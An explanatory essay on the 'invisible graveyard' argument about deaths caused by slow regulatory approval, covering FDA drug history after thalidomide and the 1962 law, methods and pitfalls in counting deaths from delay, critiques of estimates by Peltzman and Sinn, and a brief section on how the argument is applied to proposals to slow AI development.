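# Deaths from regulatory delay: drug approval, genetically modified crops, DDT, and what they imply for AI

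## What is the invisible graveyard?

The invisible graveyard is a metaphor for people who died because a beneficial product came late or never, and whose deaths nobody traces to the delay. It grew out of arguments about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must find a new medicine safe and effective before a company may sell it. This kind of rule is called premarket approval. People who use the metaphor are usually accusing regulators of killing patients through caution that appears to protect the public.

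The argument relies mostly on three precedents. Critics of the FDA say that Americans died of heart attacks and other illnesses while effective drugs, some already on sale in Europe, were awaiting approval. Golden Rice is genetically engineered to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its supporters say that opposition and excessive regulation left children to go blind or die from vitamin A deficiency. Environmentalists began campaigning for limits on the insecticide DDT in the 1960s, and some critics say those limits let malaria kill millions.

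### Where the phrase comes from

The reasoning is much older than the phrase. In his 1850 essay *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat describes a boy who breaks a shopkeeper's window. The neighbours say that glaziers need to make a living too. They see the six francs the glazier earns, but not the shoes or book the shopkeeper would otherwise have bought. Bastiat used this reasoning to criticise economic policies such as public works and tariffs. The FDA's critics apply it to drug approval, where the unseen loss is a patient who would have lived if a drug had been approved sooner.

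Milton Friedman made the case to a mass audience in January 1973, in a *Newsweek* column that called for the FDA's abolition. That July Reason (1973), a libertarian magazine, cited the column alongside a study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who had tried to weigh the benefits of stricter drug law against its costs. Friedman made the case most fully in *Free to Choose* (1980), where he argued that the people a drug might have saved are not around to protest, and their families have no way of knowing. American Experiment's *Milton Friedman on the FDA* reprints the passage. Around 1990 Sam Kazman, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, described the victims of delay as politically "invisible". In CEI's *Deadly Overcaution* he asked a question that critics still ask: if a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow, how many people died yesterday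 waiting for it? The economist Walter Williams titled an October 2010 column "Invisible Victims", as the blog Cafe Hayek (2021) records.

The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that the victims of a wrongly withheld drug lie "in an invisible graveyard" in *A Deadly Caution*, which the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) published on 27 August 2015. A version had appeared first on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He may well have used the phrase before then, since he had been making the same argument for years. A New Zealand blog, Utopia, You Are Standing in It, soon asked in *How big is Medsafe's invisible graveyard?* how many people that country's medicines regulator had put in one. In December 2018, *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (Williams 2018) treated the phrase as an established term and defined it for readers.

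Economists have done the most to spread the idea, but they agree on it less than its advocates suggest. *Quotations*, a page on a website critical of the FDA, lists economists who favour looser approval, including Friedman and Peltzman. It reports finding only three who dissent, but describes the list as incomplete. Daniel Klein and William Davis asked economists whether the US should automatically approve any drug that one of five foreign agencies had approved. Of the 467 who gave an answer other than "no opinion", 53 percent thought this would be an improvement and 29 percent disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution.

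### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by letting through a harmful or useless product (a false approval) or by keeping out or delaying a good one (a false rejection). Statisticians speak of type I and type II errors, but writers number them differently. In a drug trial the starting assumption is that the drug does nothing, so a type I error means passing a useless drug. Tabarrok uses the terms that way, while Williams reverses them.

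For a given amount of evidence, a regulator can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. A simple way to write the problem is:

expected harm = P(bad) × α × H + P(good) × β × B

Here P(bad) and P(good) are the chances that a drug entering trials is bad or good. The chance that a bad drug passes is α, and the chance that a good one fails is β. H is the harm from a bad drug, and B is the benefit that patients lose when a good one is not approved. Lowering α raises β unless the trial enrolls more patients. The best value of α depends on the disease because H and B do.

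Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo did a fuller version of this calculation, using US data on deaths and disability from each major disease, and Tabarrok summarised it in his 2015 post. The usual standard sets α at 2.5 percent, so one useless drug in forty passes by luck. For pancreatic cancer they put the best value at 27.9 percent, because a patient with almost no chance of survival loses far more by missing a good drug than by trying a useless one. For prostate cancer the best value was 1.2 percent, stricter than current practice. Tabarrok stressed that where the calculation favoured a stricter standard, the difference from current practice was much smaller. He also thought that it understated the harm of caution, since it treated the supply of drugs as fixed, whereas bigger trials cost more and so discourage firms from developing drugs.

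He also pointed out that doctors keep watching a drug after it goes on sale, and a bad one can be withdrawn, but a rejected drug is rarely reconsidered. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page on the same website as the list of economists, goes further and suggests that false rejections are the more harmful error because nothing corrects them.

The victims of a harmful drug are easiest to identify when the harm is as distinctive as deformed limbs. If a drug slightly raised the rate of ordinary heart attacks, its victims would be as anonymous as those of a delayed drug, because doctors would attribute the deaths to disease in both cases. Mistaken approvals can therefore create an invisible graveyard too. Kazman cites a report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor that works for Congress, which found that more than half of the drugs introduced from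 1976 to 1985 had side effects that were discovered only after approval. He took this as proof that nobody can know everything in advance, but it also means that patients carried the risk until somebody noticed.

### Who gets the blame

Friedman asked his readers to imagine being the official who decides whether to approve a drug. Their names would be on every front page if they approved another thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects abroad and led Congress to tighten US drug law in 1962. Hardly anyone would know if they refused a drug that would have saved thousands of people. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who had held up thalidomide in the United States, received a gold medal from President Kennedy. Friedman concluded that even able and devoted officials would lean towards refusal, and that replacing them would not help because their successors would face the same pressure.

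Some testimony from inside the agency supports him. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, said in 1974 that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too many to count. Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. His supervisor accepted the evidence but refused to sign, for fear of how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. Miller's account is good evidence of a motive, but it is one critic's recollection and doesn't show how much time such fears added across the agency.

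The argument also depends on the people hurt by delay staying silent, and many do not. A company with an application pending knows what each month of delay costs it. Friedman granted this but thought the public would dismiss the company as greedy. Patients can also organise. In October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated at FDA headquarters, and the agency eased access to experimental drugs. It had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, after a review of only 107 days. Kazman called AIDS the major exception and credited gay political power.

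That may be a fair description of 1990, but pressure for speed has gone well beyond one disease. *Fast Track* (Messner 2008) examines a series of US laws and regulations from the 1980s and 1990s meant to speed up drug development and approval, and *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* follows similar reforms since 1980 in the United States and the European Union. Politicians who cared only about false approvals would probably not have made these reforms.

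Approval speed also varies within the FDA. According to Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok, Joseph DiMasi and Chris Milne reviewed nearly 200 products from 2004 to 2012 and found that the cancer and antiviral divisions approved drugs about twice as fast as the average and three times as fast as the slowest divisions. They attribute this to productivity. Pressure from patients could also explain it, since cancer and HIV patients are among the best organised in medicine.

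The evidence on companies is less clear. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, analysed 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Large firms got quicker decisions, mainly because reviewers knew them from earlier applications and because the agency favoured early entrants to a disease. Neither reason involves lobbying or fear of scandal. The blame asymmetry seems to be a real tendency that varies in strength by disease and decade, but it cannot by itself show that an agency is too slow.

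### The precautionary principle

Caution also has a philosophical basis in the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty about serious harm does not rule out protective action, or even requires it. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* quotes it. Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." cost-effective steps to prevent it.

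This is a weak version of the principle. The threat has to be serious, the remedy has to justify its expense, and the text does not require anyone to prove that a new product is safe. Under a strong version, the proponent of a product or activity must prove its safety before going ahead. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued after a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin, put the burden of proof on the proponent. US drug approval works similarly, since a new drug stays off the market until the FDA makes a positive finding. According to its critics, a Philippine appeals court moved towards the strong version when it halted Golden Rice because of plausible but uncertain harm.

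The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If a plausible chance of serious harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids approving a drug that might be dangerous, but it also forbids refusing the drug, because refusal might seriously harm the patients who need it. The strong version therefore gives no guidance. Sunstein thought that people fail to notice this because they attend to some risks, usually the new and vivid ones, and neglect others. The deaths in the invisible graveyard result from neglected risks. He did not object to the weak version, and he left room for special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

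A defender of the strong version can answer that a burden of proof is not a ban. It determines who must produce the evidence and who loses when evidence is missing, and the company that will profit from a product is well placed to test it. This answer makes the charge of incoherence much weaker, but patients still have to wait while the company gathers its proof, so the harm from delay remains.

### Late, slow or never developed

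Writers often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The narrowest is that one product came late, which depends on the facts about that product. The standard example is beta-blockers, heart drugs that several European countries approved in the 1970s to prevent second heart attacks. The FDA approved the first for this use in 1981 and said that it might save up to 17,000 lives a year. CEI's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* infers that as many as 100,000 people may have died waiting, roughly six years of deaths at the maximum rate. Williams repeated the figure in 2018 without the "may".

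A single late drug, however many people it would have saved, cannot show that a whole approval system is too slow, because any system that stops some bad drugs will also delay some good ones. The evidence has to cover all drugs and both kinds of error, delaying good drugs and approving bad ones. Kazman made a start by comparing countries. Of 204 new drugs introduced in the United States from 1977 to 1987, 114 had already been available in Britain, for an average of more than five years. Of 186 introduced in Britain, only 41 had already been available in the United States, for an average of two and a half years. These figures measure drug lag, the time between a drug's availability in one country and in another. To judge the system, one would still have to work out how many lives the missing drugs would have saved and subtract the harm that the slower review prevented.

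Drug loss refers to drugs that nobody developed because approval cost too much or took too long. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) separates the victims of drug loss from those of late drugs. There is some evidence that slow approval deters development. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, reports that manufacturers are less likely to develop drugs for diseases where FDA reviews take longer. The number of deaths is far harder to establish, since there is no drug to test and every estimate depends on a model of what companies would have invented. It is also unclear which deaths belong in the category. Tabarrok has written that price controls would add to the invisible graveyard by reducing research, and by that standard so would any policy that makes research less profitable.

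### Why the argument has reached AI

Proposals to slow AI have recently entered ordinary politics. In July 2026, staff from rival AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI development. The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Fortune, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace.

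Two weeks later, Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching Its Full Potential in Healthcare?* (2026) replied with the graveyard argument that a slowdown would mean missed insights and delayed diagnoses. The column's examples include software that helps doctors read scans, and it complains that the political debate treats such tools and the most capable general-purpose models as one technology. If a limit on the general-purpose models would leave the scan-reading software alone, that complaint weakens the column's case against Amodei.

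The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the reasoning to AI far more capable than people, which does not exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have risky surgery, because people are already dying of causes that such an AI might remove. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that "now or never" is a false choice. They argue that a rushed attempt would kill everyone and deliver none of the benefits, and that the alternative is to take the time to do the work properly.

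## How are deaths from a delay counted?

Most death tolls in this debate come from a multiplication, though few authors write it out. In full it looks like this:

net deaths = (N × r × e × u × t) − P

- N is the number of people each year who have the condition that the product treats.
- r is their risk of dying from it within the year if they go without the product.
- e is the share of those deaths that the product prevents among people who use it, beyond what existing treatment already prevents.
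- u is uptake, the share of eligible people who would have used the product.
- t is the number of years of delay that the rule caused, which may be fewer than the years people waited.
- P is the number of deaths that the rule prevented.

In poor countries, N and r are often rough estimates. GiveWell, a group that recommends charities to donors, warns in its *Guidance on Burden* that even large surveys often include too few people to give a precise death rate for one region. It advises analysts to investigate figures that look odd, such as a doubling of malaria in a single year, before using them.

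In an invented example, 500,000 people have a serious lung disease each year, and 4 percent of them, or 20,000, die of it. A new drug prevents a quarter of the deaths among people who take it, and 60 percent of patients would take it. Each year of delay therefore causes 20,000 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 3,000 deaths, and the regulator's three-year delay causes 9,000. During the delay, extra trials show that the highest dose is dangerous. The company drops that dose, which prevents 1,000 deaths, so the net toll of the delay is 8,000.

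| Change to the example | Calculation | Net deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 3 − 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Half the uptake | 20,000 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 3 − 1,000 | 3,500 |
| The rule caused only one of the three years | 20,000 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 1 − 1,000 | 2,000 |
| The same patients already take an older drug that prevents 15 percent of deaths | 20,000 × 0.10 × 0.6 × 3 − 1,000 | 2,600 |
| All three changes together | 20,000 × 0.10 × 0.3 × 1 − 1,000 | −400 |

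With all three changes, the rule saves 400 lives. None of the changes is extreme, and none alters the disease or the drug. Errors also compound because the terms are multiplied together. An author who overstates e, u and t by 50% each will overstate the deaths from delay more than threefold.

### Five tests

Five questions catch the commonest mistakes.

1. Did the product work? A drug can improve a surrogate endpoint (a measurement, such as a steadier heartbeat, that stands in for survival) without helping anyone live longer. In that case e is zero and the delay killed nobody.
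2. Was it ready? Some authors start the clock when scientists announce a discovery. The years that developers then spend finding the right dose, or breeding a crop that farmers can grow, would have passed under any rule.
3. Did the rule cause the delay? Companies also run out of money, lose interest or make mistakes. Authors who blame the regulator for the whole wait make t too large.
4. Would people have used it? Price, distance from a clinic and distrust all keep people from products that are legally on sale. Authors who ignore this set u at 100 percent.
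5. What harm did the rule prevent? Authors who skip this question set P at zero.

The question about cause is usually the hardest, because answering it requires estimating what would have happened without the rule. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* uses three comparisons: the United States before and after 1962, the United States and other countries, and approved and "off-label" uses of drugs, where doctors prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA has not assessed. Each comparison has a weakness. Much else changed in medicine after 1962. Other countries also regulate drugs, so comparing them with the United States shows the effect of a stricter rule, not the effect of having a rule at all. Off-label drugs have already passed the FDA's safety tests for another use.

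How quickly people start using a drug can also depend on whether a regulator has evaluated it. Ramachandran (2025) told a US Senate committee that insurers, doctors and writers of clinical guidelines all rely on the FDA's evaluations. A drug sold without an FDA evaluation might reach patients slowly, because fewer insurers would pay for it and fewer doctors would trust it.

### Counting only the successes

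People who count deaths from drug delays usually start with drugs that doctors now prescribe, find some that were approved late, and add up the lives each could have saved. Every drug they count works, because they choose only from drugs that passed review. The count therefore leaves out the bad drugs that the same rules stopped and the harm those drugs would have done.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade group, tracked drugs through trials from 2011 to 2020. Sinn's *Ubiquitous Pragmatic Trial Impact Analysis*, a self-published proposal for cheaper trials, quotes the results. Phase I trials check a drug's safety in a small group, while Phases II and III mainly test whether it works. Of the drugs that entered Phase II, 30.7 percent went on to Phase III, and 58.1 percent of those won approval, so about 18 percent of the drugs that entered Phase II were approved.

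Suppose that every drug went on sale after Phase I, that each one that works saves 3,000 lives a year, and that each of the others causes 500 deaths a year through side effects and through patients giving up a better treatment. Counting only the successes gives 3,000 lives saved per drug, but the average across all the drugs is 0.18 × 3,000 − 0.82 × 500 = 130 lives a year. If a bad drug causes 700 deaths instead of 500, the average falls below zero. The numbers of lives saved and lost are invented, and the calculation is a little unfair to the FDA's critics, since companies also abandon good drugs for lack of money and doctors would learn to avoid the worst ones. Still, releasing every drug after Phase I has a far smaller benefit than releasing only the good ones early, which would require knowing which ones are good.

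The medical researcher Thomas Chalmers wrote of a "graveyard of discarded therapies", meaning that many patients in trials had been lucky to be in the group that did not get the new treatment. A reader quotes the passage in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale. Kinch and Griesenauer, whom Sinn cites, counted about 1,600 medicines available that year and found that 880 of them later disappeared. A list of drugs that arrived late leaves these out. Some probably did nothing for patients, but others may have worked and earned too little to pay for a trial.

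The problem remains even when a paper acknowledges both errors. Williams, Joffe and Slonim (2016) say in *Health Options Foreclosed* that a regulator should minimise the total deaths from harmful drugs and from unavailable ones. They then illustrate the harm of strictness with products that the FDA delayed, but such examples cover only the deaths from unavailable drugs.

### Deaths, life-years and DALYs

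The unit an author chooses can make the same delay look trivial or terrible. A death toll gives equal weight to a person of 80 and a child of two. Life-years weight each death by the time the person would otherwise have had left, so a count of them depends on a figure for life expectancy, as *Metrics Components* explains. Disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) also include illness that doesn't kill. VIMC's *General Guidance for DALYs calculation* (2019), written for researchers who model the effects of vaccines, defines them as years of healthy life lost to death and to non-fatal illness or impairment:

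DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with the illness × its weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

Three more invented delays rank differently under each measure. A delay to a heart drug causes 1,000 deaths among people with 12 years left to live, a loss of 12,000 life-years. A delay to a vaccine causes the deaths of 1,000 toddlers with 75 years left, a loss of 75,000 life-years. A delay to an arthritis drug kills nobody but leaves 500,000 people in pain for a year, which is 50,000 DALYs at a disability weight of 0.1. The heart drug and vaccine delays are equally bad when measured by deaths, and the arthritis delay counts as zero. The vaccine delay is about six times as bad as the heart drug delay when measured by life-years. The arthritis delay is also worse than the heart drug delay when measured by DALYs.

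Death tolls also don't show how much longer a "saved" person lives. Saving a life means postponing a death, perhaps by 60 years for a vaccine and by three months for a cancer drug. Counting life-years accounts for this difference, but readers easily mistake life-years for lives. The 1.4 million that critics often quote for Golden Rice, for example, is a number of life-years.

### The 102 million estimate

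The broadest estimate is that the 1962 law caused about 102 million deaths worldwide by 2024. The law, known as the Kefauver-Harris amendments, required proof that a new drug worked, in addition to the proof of safety that the FDA had required since 1938. The estimate comes from a companion paper to Sinn's proposal, which he also published himself rather than in a peer-reviewed journal. He treats the estimate as a lower bound because it leaves out drugs that nobody developed.

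BIO puts the average time from the start of Phase I to approval at 10.5 years. Sinn subtracts 2.3 years for Phase I and attributes the remaining 8.2 to the efficacy requirement. He also credits modern medicine with saving about 12 million lives a year, including 4.5 million through vaccines, 3.3 million through treatment of heart and circulatory disease and 1.5 million through cancer treatment. The proposal does not show how he gets from these figures to 102 million, but 102 million divided by 8.2 is 12.4 million, so the total appears to be all the lives modern medicine saves in 8.2 years.

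There is a logic to this. If every treatment had arrived 8.2 years sooner, the world would have reached today's level of protection 8.2 years sooner, and the gain would be 8.2 extra years at that level. But this holds only if medicine saved nobody before 1962. Otherwise the extra lives are roughly

8.2 × (lives saved per year now − lives saved per year in 1962)

Penicillin and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and polio were all in use by then, so the 1962 figure was well above zero.

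The products mostly worked, so the estimate passes the first test. It does much worse on readiness. Sinn treats a drug as ready at the end of Phase I, when the typical trial has enrolled 33 people and nobody knows whether the drug helps. Measles vaccination is an important example because, by the figures Sinn cites, it accounts for 61 percent of all the lives that vaccines have saved in the past 50 years. The United States licensed the vaccine in 1963. Licensing it 8.2 years earlier would have meant early 1955, before anyone had a measles vaccine to test.

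The estimate also assumes that the law caused the whole 8.2-year lag. This assumption is common. A post on Econlib, a free-market economics website, claims that the efficacy requirement added almost a decade to drug development. But researchers tested whether treatments worked long before Congress required it. In 1954 they enrolled more than a million American children in a trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, because doctors and parents wanted to know whether it worked. Without the law, companies would surely have run fewer and smaller trials, but they would have run some. If the law caused a third of the lag, the estimate falls from 102 million to 34 million.

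The estimate depends even more on which countries the law affected. The 12 million lives are a worldwide figure, but the law is American. If it had delayed drugs only for Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's people, the proportional toll would be around 4 million. That is too low, because companies develop many drugs with the American market in mind, so a delay there holds them up everywhere. But the full 102 million would be right only if every other country had waited for the FDA and had no efficacy rule of its own.

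The 12 million figure reflects uptake through today's clinics, vaccination campaigns and prescribing habits, which took decades to build. Sinn's method shifts all of these 8.2 years earlier, along with the drugs.

To compare the harm from delay with the harm the FDA prevents, Sinn starts from a separate forecast of 416 million future deaths. He assumes that medicine will eventually prevent 92.6 percent of deaths from disease and that the efficacy requirement delays this by 8.2 years. He converts those deaths into 7.94 billion DALYs, mostly by assuming 17 lost years per death, and claims that delay does 3,070 times as much harm as the FDA prevents. That ratio implies that the FDA has prevented about 2.6 million DALYs, or about 150,000 deaths at 17 years each. Sinn also attributes between 38,000 and 55,000 deaths to a single painkiller, Vioxx, which had passed FDA review. His ratio therefore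 implies that all the drugs kept off the market since 1962 would together have done only about three or four times as much damage as Vioxx. In *The Invisible Graveyard*, Pandolfi puts the ratio of deaths at up to 4 to 1, so popular estimates of how the harm from delay compares with the harm prevented differ by a factor of more than 700.

Sinn gives a range of 37 to 214 million around his central figure. Such a range can reflect uncertainty about the length of the lag, but it does not cover the possibility that the law caused only a small part of that lag. He has calculated roughly how many lives modern medicine saves in eight years. The law may have caused a great many deaths, but his method cannot measure how many.

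### Drugs that nobody developed

The phrase "drug lag" became common soon after the 1962 law, according to Econlib. Deaths from a lag are comparatively easy to count because the drug exists. Trials show how well it works, sales show who uses it, and its approval date in another country roughly indicates the delay. Authors still disagree about these inputs, and death toll estimates for the beta-blocker delay range from 30,000 to 100,000. For drug loss, N, e and u are all unknown, so an author has to estimate both the number of missing drugs and the good each would have done.

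Researchers usually estimate the number of missing drugs by comparing how many new drugs appeared before and after a rule changed, which doesn't separate the rule's effect from anything else that changed at the same time. The number of deaths each missing drug would have prevented is even more uncertain. Rethink Priorities, in *Historical Global Health R&D "hits"*, estimated how many deaths several successful products will prevent before something better replaces them. The estimates range from a few tens of thousands for rectal artesunate, an emergency malaria treatment, to a few million for injectable artesunate and the HIV drug dolutegravir. If ten drugs are missing, the death toll depends almost entirely on whether one of them would have prevented as many deaths as dolutegravir.

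Deaths from missing drugs, meaning those that never reached the market, can be estimated from the average benefit of drugs that did. *Pharmaceutical knowledge-capital accumulation and longevity* (2002) compares the stock of FDA-approved drugs for each disease with changes in the ages at which people died of it. An author could take the average benefit of a new drug from such a study and multiply it by the number of missing drugs. However, diseases that attract new drugs may also attract better surgery and earlier diagnosis, so some of the measured benefit may not come from the drugs. The missing drugs could also be worse than average if companies abandon their weakest prospects first, or better if companies abandon drugs that work well but treat rare diseases or poor patients.

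Truth on the Market's *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023) says it is possible, "perhaps even probable", that the drug lag after 1962 killed more people than the extra caution saved, but concedes that the historical harm is hard to assess accurately. The harm from drug loss is the hardest to assess. It could still be larger than the harm from lag, because a lag ends when the drug arrives, while a drug that nobody develops stays missing until someone finds a substitute.

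## Did slow drug approval cost lives in the United States?

Critics blame the drug lag on a law passed after the thalidomide disaster, which the United States mostly escaped. A West German company began selling the drug in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women. In 1961 German doctors linked it to a surge in babies born with missing or badly deformed limbs. Around 10,000 babies worldwide had severe defects.

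An American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey at the FDA. Under the 1938 law, approval became automatic unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Kelsey thought the company had tested the drug inadequately, and she kept asking for more evidence. She never formally rejected the application. The company withdrew it after the reports from Europe, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*.

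Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimates that approving thalidomide would have harmed about 10,000 American babies if the drug had done as much damage in the United States as it did worldwide. His worst case is 19,000, a figure from Peltzman based on West German rates.

Thalidomide reached some Americans anyway, because companies could hand out unapproved drugs for testing with almost no supervision. The political scientist David Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the company distributed 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had deformed babies. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

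Critics say that Kelsey was lucky. Thirteen of 22 later animal experiments with thalidomide failed to reveal the birth defects, so more laboratory tests might well have cleared the drug. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article for the Cato Institute (2024), add that the FDA would probably have approved it eventually. But Kelsey's delay helped whether or not she knew about the birth defects, because women in other countries took the drug while she waited and the danger became obvious. Part of the benefit of a drug lag comes from waiting while patients elsewhere bear the risk. Gieringer argues that if every country had been as cautious as the United States, Americans might have been the ones to discover what thalidomide did.

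### What the 1962 law changed

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on drugs of doubtful value that companies sold at high prices. FDA's *The Story Of The Laws Behind The Labels* (1981) describes how thalidomide drew public attention to a bill that was already pending. Congress passed it unanimously in 1962.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required evidence that a drug worked to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". They also ended the automatic approval of drugs once a deadline passed. Companies had to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, the FDA could stop the trial, and researchers had to get participants' consent.

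The burden of proof grew quickly. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. According to Gieringer, developing a drug by 1976 cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

Hooper and Henderson call the law a second thalidomide disaster. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* reprints their claim that the law would have done little to prevent the first one and has led to "six decades of lost lives". They are right that requiring proof of efficacy would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. But if the law's controls on testing had been in force, doctors could not have given thalidomide to 20,000 people so casually, and the women among them would have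 known they were taking an experimental drug.

The death toll also depends on how much the efficacy rule changed the review of lifesaving drugs. FDA Commissioner George Larrick testified in 1964 that the agency had considered whether such drugs worked even before the rule, because judging whether a dangerous drug was safe required weighing its benefits. But the agency could not require proof that a drug worked. The rule therefore raised an existing standard for cancer and heart drugs and introduced a new one for mild sedatives and cough medicines.

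### The drugs that did not work

The FDA lacked the staff to apply the new standard to the drugs it had approved since 1938, so the National Academy of Sciences recruited panels of outside doctors for the Drug Efficacy Study. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products. It judged 2,225 effective and 1,051 (nearly a third) ineffective, with 167 still undecided.

The *Glossary* on a website critical of the FDA objects that 160 doctors decided for the whole nation, using published studies, their own experience and intuition. That is a reasonable complaint about borderline cases, but it is less likely to account for a thousand failures, particularly since companies could respond to an unfavourable verdict with new evidence.

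Doctors gave the hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. It did not work, and it caused vaginal cancer in some of their daughters. Gieringer's table of drug disasters lists 150 deaths and 400 other serious casualties from DES in the United States, and he grants that it would have failed the 1962 test. Most of the 1,051 failures probably did far less damage, but the number of deaths they caused is unknown, and subtracting nothing for them assumes that it was zero.

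### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman asked whether the law had left drug buyers better off, in a study that the economist Casey Mulligan has since reworked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, began by estimating how many drugs companies would have introduced without it. His equation, rounded, was:

new drugs in a year = −2,990 + 471 × log(prescriptions) + 46 × log(spending on doctors) − 0.67 × (drugs introduced since 1945)

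Prescriptions and spending on doctors are averages centred two years earlier, because a drug took about two years to develop. The last term reflects the idea that companies introduce new drugs more slowly as the market fills up. Peltzman fitted the equation to data from 1948 to 1962, when it accounted for 80 percent of the variation, and then projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced about 16. He attributed the entire gap to the law.

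A fall in the number of new drugs would do no harm if the missing ones were worthless, so Peltzman looked for signs that doctors had been prescribing worthless drugs. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, sales of a new drug should drop as doctors learned the truth. Sales barely dropped, and new drugs from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3 percent of sales in their categories after one year and the same share after four. From the small fall in price that did occur, he estimated that buyers wasted only about $0.4 million on a year's new drugs in the first year.

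Peltzman then estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for the drugs and what they did pay. The drop in new drugs cost buyers $300 million to $400 million a year, and weaker competition raised prices, costing them another $50 million. Even on assumptions favourable to the law, it saved buyers no more than $100 million to $150 million in waste. He concluded that the law was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on Americans' $5 billion of annual drug purchases.

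The fall in new drugs is the firmest part of the study, and the law probably caused much of it, but not all. Introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Donald Kennedy, then FDA commissioner, argued in "A Calm Look at 'Drug Lag'" (1978) that the slowdown started before the law took effect and happened in other countries too. Peltzman's equation tracks the earlier drop, but this is weak evidence because he fitted it to those same years. His comparison with Britain is better evidence. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61 and only 0.52 in 1966–71. If companies had just become more careful after thalidomide, the same should have happened in Britain, where doctors had actually prescribed it. Steven Wiggins, using data from the 1970s alone, later estimated that regulation cut introductions by 60 percent.

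The estimate of waste is weaker, because steady sales do not show that a drug works. Doctors can go on prescribing a useless drug for years if patients would have recovered without it. Peltzman also checked his result against expert opinion, and one check gave some evidence against it. Based on American Medical Association ratings, 16 of 80 drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 looked ineffective or no better than a cheaper or stronger alternative, compared with nine of 94 introduced from 1964 to 1970. The proportion fell by half, and the proportion in the worst group fell from 10 percent to 2 percent. With so few drugs this could be chance, and Peltzman calculated that the money at stake was still small compared with the benefits of the missing drugs.

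His main figures also cover only new chemical compounds. Before 1962, companies introduced about 41 of these a year, along with almost 300 other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs. He assumed that the net benefit of those other products was zero. This may be why his results are so much more favorable than the Drug Efficacy Study's, which covered combinations as well.

Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins published a critical comment on Peltzman's study in the same journal in 1975. Gieringer lists it among the disputes over Peltzman's economic method. He also objects that Peltzman blamed regulation for the whole slowdown and valued drugs by what companies earned, although worthless patent medicines had once made fortunes.

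Peltzman, whom people often cite when they say that the FDA kills, measured the loss in dollars and left drug safety to a longer study. According to Seidman's summary of that study, Peltzman thought it safest to conclude that the law had so far neither produced significant safety benefits nor blocked or delayed any extraordinary medical advance. He suspected that Americans would gain from accepting more risk of another thalidomide in exchange for faster approval, but that argument is about the future and does not support claims of a large death toll in the 1960s.

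### Drugs that Britain had first

When Peltzman testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that he name "just one significant drug" that Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs but declined to argue about pharmacology. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that reached patients in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them, and surveyed doctors in both countries. He found that Britain was well ahead. British doctors thought the extra drugs important, while many American doctors had never heard of them. Wardell also looked for harm that American caution had prevented, found little, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained from that caution.

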